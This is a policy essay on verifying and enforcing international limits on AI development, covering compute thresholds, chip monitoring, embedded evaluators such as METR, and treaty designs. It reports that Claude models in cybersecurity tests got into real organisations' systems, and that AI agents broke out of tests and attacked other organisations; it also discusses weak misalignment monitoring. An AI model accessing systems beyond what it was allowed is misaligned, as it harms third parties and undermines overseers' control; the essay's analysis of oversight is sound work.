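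A cross-border pact would need permission from more than one government. The American antitrust defence for oil companies has no force in Europe, so the European Commission granted the IEA's arrangement a separate exemption in 1983. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, with some exceptions. If Google and Alibaba wanted to make a pact to slow AI development, they would need a legal basis in the United States, the European Union and China.

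## Checking compliance inside AI companies

Companies that distrust each other need both legal permission to slow down together and a way to check that the others are complying. Google, for example, would slow down only if somebody could confirm that Alibaba was doing the same, and most of the evidence would be inside Alibaba's buildings or on its computers.

### What an outsider would need to find out

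The evidence outside inspectors need to check compliance depends on the agreement. For a cap on training compute, they need to know how much a company used. For a limit on capabilities, they need tests of what its models can do, and for a promise of safeguards, they need proof that staff applied them. Under any of these agreements, they would also have to look for work the company never declared.

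| Question | Visible from outside | Visible on a site visit | Needs the company's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute did a training run use? | Size of the data centre, its power supply, chip sales | Number and type of chips, electricity meters | Records of how long and how hard the chips worked |
| What can the model do? | Behaviour of released versions | Very little, since the model is a file | Tests of unreleased versions |
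| Did staff apply the safeguards? | Whether released models refuse dangerous requests | Locks, guards and entry logs | Training records, monitoring logs, interviews |
| Is there undeclared work? | Construction, heat, unexplained chip purchases | Undeclared chips in a declared building | A full list of projects, which outsiders must partly take on trust |

Safeguards are especially hard to check because the company itself may not know whether they worked. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material to share with METR, the non-profit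 evaluator. These contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic therefore learned from preparing for an outside check before METR had read anything. But METR could not have found the fourth incident alone, because it relied on Anthropic to collect the transcripts.

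### Converting chips into compute

Compute is the easiest of the four to estimate:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose a company trains a model on 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

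8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The company in the example would exceed that threshold after about 36 days.

An inspector who had counted the chips but could not see the company's records would have to guess the utilisation. After 40 days, the chips would have performed 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% utilisation and 1.4 × 10²⁵ at 50%, so the inspector could not tell whether the company had exceeded the threshold. After 90 days, the total would be over the threshold even at 30%, at 1.9 × 10²⁵. The rule also has to specify how to count operations, because an H100 performs about twice as many a second with less precise numbers.

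Rules based on cluster size would cover different activity from rules based on the size of a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The cluster in the example is less than a tenth of that size but passes the European threshold in five weeks. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that European, American and British policies have all relied on companies' own compute figures, and that none set up an independent technical way to check them.

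Better algorithms weaken this threshold, as they would weaken the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a model that takes the 8,000 chips 36 days to train now would take 12 days next year and 4 the year after, and the threshold would no longer cover it.

The compute used to train frontier models has also doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. Raising the European threshold to 10²⁶, as some researchers recommend, would exempt the less advanced models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient ones. A compute threshold is therefore better for deciding which models to examine more closely than for measuring how dangerous they are.

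### Monitoring chips and data centres

Ansari, a computer engineer, sorts 20 proposed kinds of hardware governance by how ready they are for use. "Currently deployable" methods exist at least as functional prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no new science. Those that "require R&D" lack working prototypes, and the rest are speculative. The table gives the ratings of five methods for monitoring compute.

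| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Chips rented, and for how long | Currently deployable | Omits chips that a developer owns |
| Software that recognises training | Whether a cluster is training AI | Currently deployable where operators cooperate | Unproven where they don't |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term | Cloud companies would have to share information |
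| Power monitoring | Rough size of a cluster | Currently deployable | Cannot by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Meters built into chips | Number of operations | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Power use at this scale is hard to overlook. If each chip in the example needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the cluster draws about 11 megawatts, as much as 9,000 American homes use. That is 75 times the average power used to train BLOOM, a 2022 language model.

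Recognising training is less certain. Researchers have built software that identifies training runs with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. Suppose it is equally accurate for every kind of job, and a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training runs. The software would correctly flag 19 of the 20, but also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. An inspector could reasonably ask the company about all 68 flagged jobs, but a government that treated each flag as proof of cheating would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right.

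Meters inside the chips would give stronger evidence. One design uses small security blocks that count down an allowance of authorised computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. But somebody still has to build the meters and convince rival governments that they are reliable. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, not for proving compliance to foreign inspectors.

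Ansari cites estimates that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become common. If work started in January 2027, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that could install them.

This delay matters least for a domestic regulator, which can order a cloud company to hand over billing records and prosecute it for falsifying them. In a bilateral deal, neither government has that power over the other's companies, but satellite images, electricity data and agreed visits could confirm where the large data centres are and roughly how heavily they are used. That might be enough to check a promise to declare large data centres. A treaty body enforcing a cap would need evidence that many governments trusted and no single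 member had supplied. Ansari finds that the most useful methods for this, including chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a company trained, are also the least mature.

No meter could withstand every attempt by a determined state to tamper with it. Ansari argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave a trace, as it does on the seals nuclear inspectors use. This standard is reasonable if inspectors return often enough to find the trace in time for other governments to respond.

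### Evaluators and bank examiners

Even a perfect chip meter could not show whether a model deceives people or whether its developer skipped a safety test. Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, are meant to detect such problems. They would watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators may see, how they should report, or who should pay them.

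In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of evaluators with bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

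The legal differences are large. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and keeps examiners at the largest ones.

| | OCC examiners | Evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal law | Agreement with the company |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR evaluated one model before its release without pay |
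| Who can end their access | The government | Anthropic |
| What the public learns | Little, because examination reports are confidential | METR's published findings, after redactions |
| After a bad finding | Orders, fines, removal of managers | Bad publicity |

Anthropic's evaluators have an advantage over bank examiners only on publication. American law also makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving government before they can work for a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would partly address Karpf's worry that they will want jobs at the company they are checking.

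Legal authority doesn't guarantee good supervision. The OCC had dozens of examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's traders in London lost about $6 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Unlike INPO, which had no power to close the Peach Bottom plant, the bank supervisors had strong powers but were slow to use them.

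### Anthropic's evaluators since September

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September 2026. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is funding the work directly, although it says the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, but its evaluation team might not be.

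METR's staff began work inside Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not appear to fully meet the requirement for financial and operational independence. METR comes closer, although its access depends on Anthropic's consent.

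Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can remove confidential information from what they publish.

These are better terms than METR had earlier in the year, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. For that evaluation, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. It also tested the model during ten working days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the resulting summary (METR, 2026).

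### METR's reviews of the risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims: the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, the expected harm from their known faults is low, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of what remained.

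METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report, under terms that predated the embedded team. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

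An earlier review ended similarly. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on later tests of the model.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A regulator that asked only whether an outside reviewer agreed with the rating would have recorded two passes. That would have been a mistake, because a model's limited ability is only a temporary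 reason for calling it safe.

That review drew on much deeper access, as did a second study METR published the same day, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Deeper access came with more secrecy. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the October review, although it could have vetoed the whole document. The November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers have to trust its judgement of the removed evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

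Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026) had warned in September against relying on such judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so she thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. They need to see one another's evidence before they can develop a standard. Her objection is strongest for overall ratings of risk, because an evaluator can check whether a company ran a promised test or reported a break-in without determining how dangerous the model is.

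### Standards and penalties around the inspector

Evaluators are only one part of a working system. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, examined seven American frameworks that make organisations in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care follow security standards. It found that such frameworks need an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Fewer organisations complied where one of these was weak. Anthropic's arrangement consists almost entirely of verification. The minimum standards due under the White House accord may supply some requirements, but the accord has no penalties.

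Mitch and colleagues then compare four ways to make AI companies protect their models from theft and misuse.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Government buys only from authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
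| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements informed by case studies and interviews, and nobody has tried the four approaches on AI companies. The ratings also concern security, which is easier to inspect than how a model is disposed to behave, because a government team can test it by trying to break into a company's network.

The government-enforced version also protects whistleblowers, who could do more than routine visits to expose undeclared work. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme from defectors, and a newly hired engineer reported the illegal pipe at Princess Cruise Lines. Employees may choose to report undeclared work to an evaluator they meet regularly.

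### Secrets and foreign inspectors

An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them, but it also holds secrets from all of them. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). To prevent leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems. METR (2026) believes that neither group reached sensitive information.

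Inspections between the United States and China would be much harder. China would probably regard METR as an American organisation, and the United States would be very unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator work inside OpenAI. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Managed access, as used in inspections of chemical plants, could protect some secrets, but governments would also worry about exposing military work that uses the same models.

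The closest precedent for American inspectors examining Chinese companies' records is an accounting dispute. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused to let the board inspect auditors in China, partly to protect state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. The two sides reached a deal in August 2022. That autumn more than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading the files of two audit firms, and the board said it had received full access.

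The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Alibaba, which also develops frontier AI, stayed on the New York exchange, but five large state-owned companies announced just before the deal that they would leave. An AI agreement could lose its most sensitive members in the same way. The audit deal was also one-sided, since no Chinese inspectors read American files. Beijing would probably want equal inspection rights in an AI agreement.

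An international agency could employ inspectors from third countries and let each government reject any it distrusted, as the IAEA does. They could count chips, but both governments might still refuse to show them an unreleased model.

Inspectors could check an AI model without seeing its secrets by using a machine that displays only the result, an idea drawn from nuclear weapons research. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could measure a secret weapon component and display only whether it met agreed criteria. They demonstrated the equipment but never used it in a real inspection. An AI version might run a secret test on a model inside its developer's building and show only whether the score exceeded an agreed limit. Both sides would have to trust the machine and confirm that the developer had supplied the right model. Inspectors could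 use such a machine to enforce a limit on a test score, but evaluators would still need to question engineers about matters such as why they skipped a safety check.

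## Proposals that combine governments and companies

Several proposals for AI divide the work among companies, an international body and governments. Companies contribute technical knowledge, the international body sets or checks standards, and governments enforce them at home. Governments have this role because evaluators and international agencies can report that a company has broken a limit, but only a government can fine the company, cut off its chip supplies or keep its products out of a market. The proposals differ mainly in whom the international body would check and what a government would lose by ignoring it.

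### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its laws met agreed minimum standards and its regulator could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. The proposal leaves out military AI because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take longer.

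To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company could start such a run once its regulator had approved its plans, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban runs of that size. A data centre that rented chips to an unlicensed developer could lose its licence.

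The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves enforcement to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges other countries against ICAO's standards and can restrict the airlines of any country that falls short. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, which barred Mexican airlines from adding new services to the United States and gave them a strong reason to want their regulator's failings fixed. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

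Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits governments, and foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that do badly.

The third model, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), deals with money laundering. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 without a treaty, and it has about 40 members. Its assessors review a country's laws and judge 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks warier of dealing with them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

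FATF is probably the best guide for AI, because money, like software, crosses borders unseen. A ban on imports would be hard to apply to goods that a model had only helped to design. The ozone treaty left out goods made with CFCs but not containing them for the same reason. A workable ban would probably have to cover AI services and leave out most goods made with their help.

Trager and colleagues also suggest a way to make punishment more reliable. Punishing a country that cheats is costly, so governments usually have a reason to leave it to others. Under this proposal, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and a government would have to act to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one very large market could lead others to drop the requirement.

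Certifying countries rather than companies would also protect the companies' secrets. American officials would examine OpenAI and Chinese officials would examine Alibaba, so neither company would have to admit foreign inspectors. But each country would have to trust the other's regulator, which might want its own country's companies to win.

### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes giving the international body more direct access. He describes four institutions that could reinforce one another.

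| Institution | What it would do | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Require companies to report, and later get approval for, very large training runs | Licensing of nuclear plants |
| International AI Agency | Set standards, monitor data centres and spread the benefits of AI | IAEA |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Let members sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries the agency finds compliant | NPT |
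| Allied public–private project | Bring the US government, its allies and AI companies together to train frontier models | F-35 fighter programme |

The chip agreement provides the penalty. Belfield points out that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. He particularly wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with weak rules as tax havens attract money.

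In principle, the agreement would also offer China access to chips in return for inspections, which American export controls do not. But Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely, given Chinese anger about the export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would not inspect Chinese data centres.

Belfield's fourth institution goes further than regulation, because governments would become part-owners of the technology. He ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

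He argues, in part, that frontier training will become too expensive for companies alone, but that now looks doubtful. The British think tank Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure in 2026, without any joint government project. A government that had invested billions in a model might also be slower to stop its release than one that only regulated it.

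### Regulators without a treaty

Bank regulators have shown that they can do a lot without a treaty. In 1974 Herstatt, a West German bank, failed before paying foreign banks the dollars it owed them. The central bank governors of the leading industrial economies responded by creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee now brings together central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States and China, though its decisions have no legal force.

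In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted as half and a loan to a rich country's government counted as nothing. A bank with $100 billion in company loans, $100 billion in mortgages and $50 billion in government bonds therefore had $150 billion in weighted assets and needed $12 billion in capital. National regulators put the standard into their own rules. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it, although most of them had no seat on the committee.

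Members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision have assessed one another's rules since 2012. In 2014 they graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the committee could not penalize it. Both the EU and the United States later missed the agreed January 2023 start date for the newest standards. National regulators can apply more pressure. Since 1991, after fraud brought down the international bank BCCI, American law has required a foreign bank that wants to open a US branch to show that its home regulator supervises its whole business. An AI regulator could set the same condition for foreign developers.

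The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, applied this approach to AI in *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Their model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. They propose a similar board of technical officials for AI, a scientific panel, and talks to prevent an arms race between the United States and China. They also want technology companies to take part in governing AI, because the companies control much of what governments need to know about. Banks, by contrast, comment on the Basel Committee's drafts but do not sit on the committee.

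Canada is promoting a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a safety organisation with foreign counterparts in September 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). That week Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon said the board was urgently needed (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

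In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick predict a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping bodies with no overall authority, rather than a single board. Some would assess the science, and others would set standards, share AI's benefits or protect international security. Membership would vary with the task. Almost every country could join a scientific body, a few allies might handle sensitive technology, and companies could be full members of some groups.

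Roughly this arrangement already exists, with a UN scientific panel, European law, an industry forum and a US–Chinese dialogue. But such bodies can work against each other. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of HFCs, which the ozone treaty encouraged as substitutes for CFCs although they are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's members did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

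A single organisation would have other faults, including slow negotiations, which Cihon and colleagues illustrate with two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to cut them by 38%. A central AI body would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, and a badly designed one could block better efforts for years.

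### Europe's code of practice

The European Union already has a hybrid regime. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to fulfil them. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code for the European Commission's AI Office. About 1,000 participants, including AI companies, researchers and campaign groups, could comment on drafts.

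The final text, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. Each must write a safety framework, test for serious dangers, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and report serious incidents. Companies still choose their own thresholds, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now question the choice.

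Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law, and no Chinese developer was on the initial list. Meta must still obey the EU's AI Act. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the code or to comply in another way. Chatham House fairly describes the code as non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure, but the AI Act's duties are legally binding.

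The Commission has been able to enforce those duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and order a company to fix a problem, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

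The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not fined either company.

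The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests, so the investigations would depend on whether the law covers such incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about this, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. The Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their research. If that argument fails, the Commission will have little authority over a model at the stage when its developer knows least about it, which matters more than the size of any fine. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post, as 高 reported.

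A fine alone might not deter a large company. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of products a year, $10 billion of them in the EU. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, but deterring the company in the earlier example of a rushed release required a loss of more than $4 billion. Three months without EU sales would cost the company another $2.5 billion, bringing the total to $4 billion, so excluding it from the EU market for slightly longer would be enough.

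### One breach under each design

Suppose governments have agreed that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations. A company secretly starts a run of 3 × 10²⁶ on 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, for a model it will use only internally. The run passes the limit after 29 days and finishes after 87, leaving about eight weeks in which somebody could stop it.

| Design | Who would notice | Who could act, and how | If the company's government protects it |
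|---|---|---|---|
| Certified countries | The home regulator, or international auditors later | The home government could revoke the company's licence | The country loses its certificate, and members restrict trade with it |
| International agency and chip agreement | Agency staff monitoring data centres | The home government could stop the run | Members sell the country no more advanced chips, but the old ones keep working |
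| Allied project | Partners inside the project | A partner with a veto could refuse to approve the run | Other partners can still refuse, but have no hold over companies outside the project |
| Regime complex | Whichever body has the right information | It depends on that body's powers | The government can turn to a friendlier body |
| Stability board | Other regulators, if they share information | The home regulator could penalise the company | Other regulators can criticise it and close their own markets |
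| EU act and code | The AI Office, through reports, questions or a whistleblower | The Commission could fine the company or restrict sales, if the act applies | The EU has to decide whether to risk retaliation |

The designs differ more in the timing of their checks than in their formal powers. Auditors who assess a country every few years would not catch an 87-day training run, so certification depends on an honest home regulator. Belfield's agency would have a better chance of catching it, provided the company had declared the data centre. The European row is the least certain, because the AI Act does not cap training and a company that kept its model off the European market might have no obligations to the AI Office.

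The last column matters most when the government is powerful. A small country that exports AI services would probably give in quickly, as Mexico did over aviation. Exclusion would affect China and the United States less because they have large home markets. China already lacks free access to the best American chips, and the United States designs most of those chips, so its allies could hardly cut off its supply.

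These designs are therefore better at stopping developers from moving to lenient countries than at restraining the governments of the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. Preventing such moves would make both governments more willing to restrain their own companies, but it would not replace an agreement between them.

### The missing American law

Anyone who stopped the run in the example would need the legal power to do so. An international organisation cannot revoke a company's licence unless some country has a licensing law. Trager and colleagues say enforcement would happen through each member's domestic laws. The EU is a partial exception, since the Commission can fine companies itself, but only because member states gave it that authority.

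In 2023 Trager and colleagues expected domestic licensing of AI to emerge in the coming years. Belfield built on the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order, which no longer apply. The White House accord is voluntary, and in December 2026 the United States had no federal law that limited frontier training or required approval for it.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

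Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would depend heavily on its power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which might not help with a model it kept for internal use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to covering the run in the example. It would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

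None of the three had become law by early December. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The prospects may improve, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk reported that European officials hope the result will make a global agreement easier. But President Trump opposes global rules for AI, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

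Even the strongest of these bills would bind only companies within American jurisdiction. It would, however, make it easier to believe an American president who offered to hold OpenAI and Google to a limit, which no law now allows the government to do.

### Capture, exclusion and open models

Companies that help to write rules may bend them in their own favour. According to Chatham House, the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. Two of Trager's co-authors worked for Microsoft, though the report does not necessarily represent their employers' views. Cihon and colleagues warn that a single global body would give lobbyists one convenient target. But a large company can also afford to send people to a dozen bodies, while smaller groups cannot.

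Banking regulation shows the risk of letting companies assess themselves. In 2004 the Basel Committee let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were. Banks had pressed for this, and their models often produced lower capital requirements than the standard method. After the 2008 crisis the committee agreed that a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. AI companies also know their systems better than any regulator does, and a similar rule could let them choose their own tests while requiring a minimum set written by someone else.

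Another remedy is to balance the votes. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic members. AI companies, though, can share most of what they know without having a vote.

Poorer countries complain instead that such arrangements are unfair. FATF's roughly 40 members set standards and judge nearly every country by them, and Belfield admits that his chip agreement could seem to divide countries as unfairly as the NPT does. A country without frontier developers might also have to build an expensive regulator just to keep buying chips.

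Trager and colleagues would let the international organisation inspect companies on behalf of any government that asked, and leave penalties to that government. They also propose technical help and reserved seats for countries without frontier AI. Similar help has worked in aviation. After ICAO's 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from four countries trained its officials, and the country resolved a serious safety concern. But Chatham House finds that many poorer countries care more about access to chips and data than about regulation, so a scheme that offered them only supervision would attract few members. The agency Belfield proposes, like the IAEA, would have a duty to spread the technology's benefits as well as control its dangers.

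Open-weight models are harder to deal with. Once a developer publishes the weights, anybody with enough chips can run the model, which takes far less computing power than training it. No certificate or chip agreement can recall the copies. The main source of the problem is large companies, many of them Chinese, that can afford to train a model and choose to give it away. Belfield expects rising costs to put frontier training beyond open-source groups, but that would not stop these companies from releasing their models.

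A club of countries could still require its own developers to pass a safety test before publishing weights, but this would only delay the free availability of comparable models, because developers outside the club could publish theirs. If outside models are about seven months behind, as Finke estimates for China, members would have that long to repair vulnerable software or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The delay would reduce the harm from some kinds of misuse but would help much less against a model that could escape its developer's control.

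### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that governments will adopt any of these designs soon. It argues that a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing hurts politicians more than cooperating. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees little reason to accept limits from abroad. China will not let outsiders examine confidential model weights. Regulators also have far fewer resources than the companies. Britain's AI Safety Institute began with £100 million for two years, less than the largest private laboratories spend in a week.

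A good deal of historical evidence supports this view. The Basel Committee was formed after a bank failure, the Financial Stability Board was formed after a financial crash, and American nuclear operators began inspecting one another after Three Mile Island. But these cases exaggerate how often crises lead to new regimes, because histories of regulation rarely cover the crises that led to none. The European Union also adopted its AI Act without a catastrophe, although it needed agreement only among its own members.

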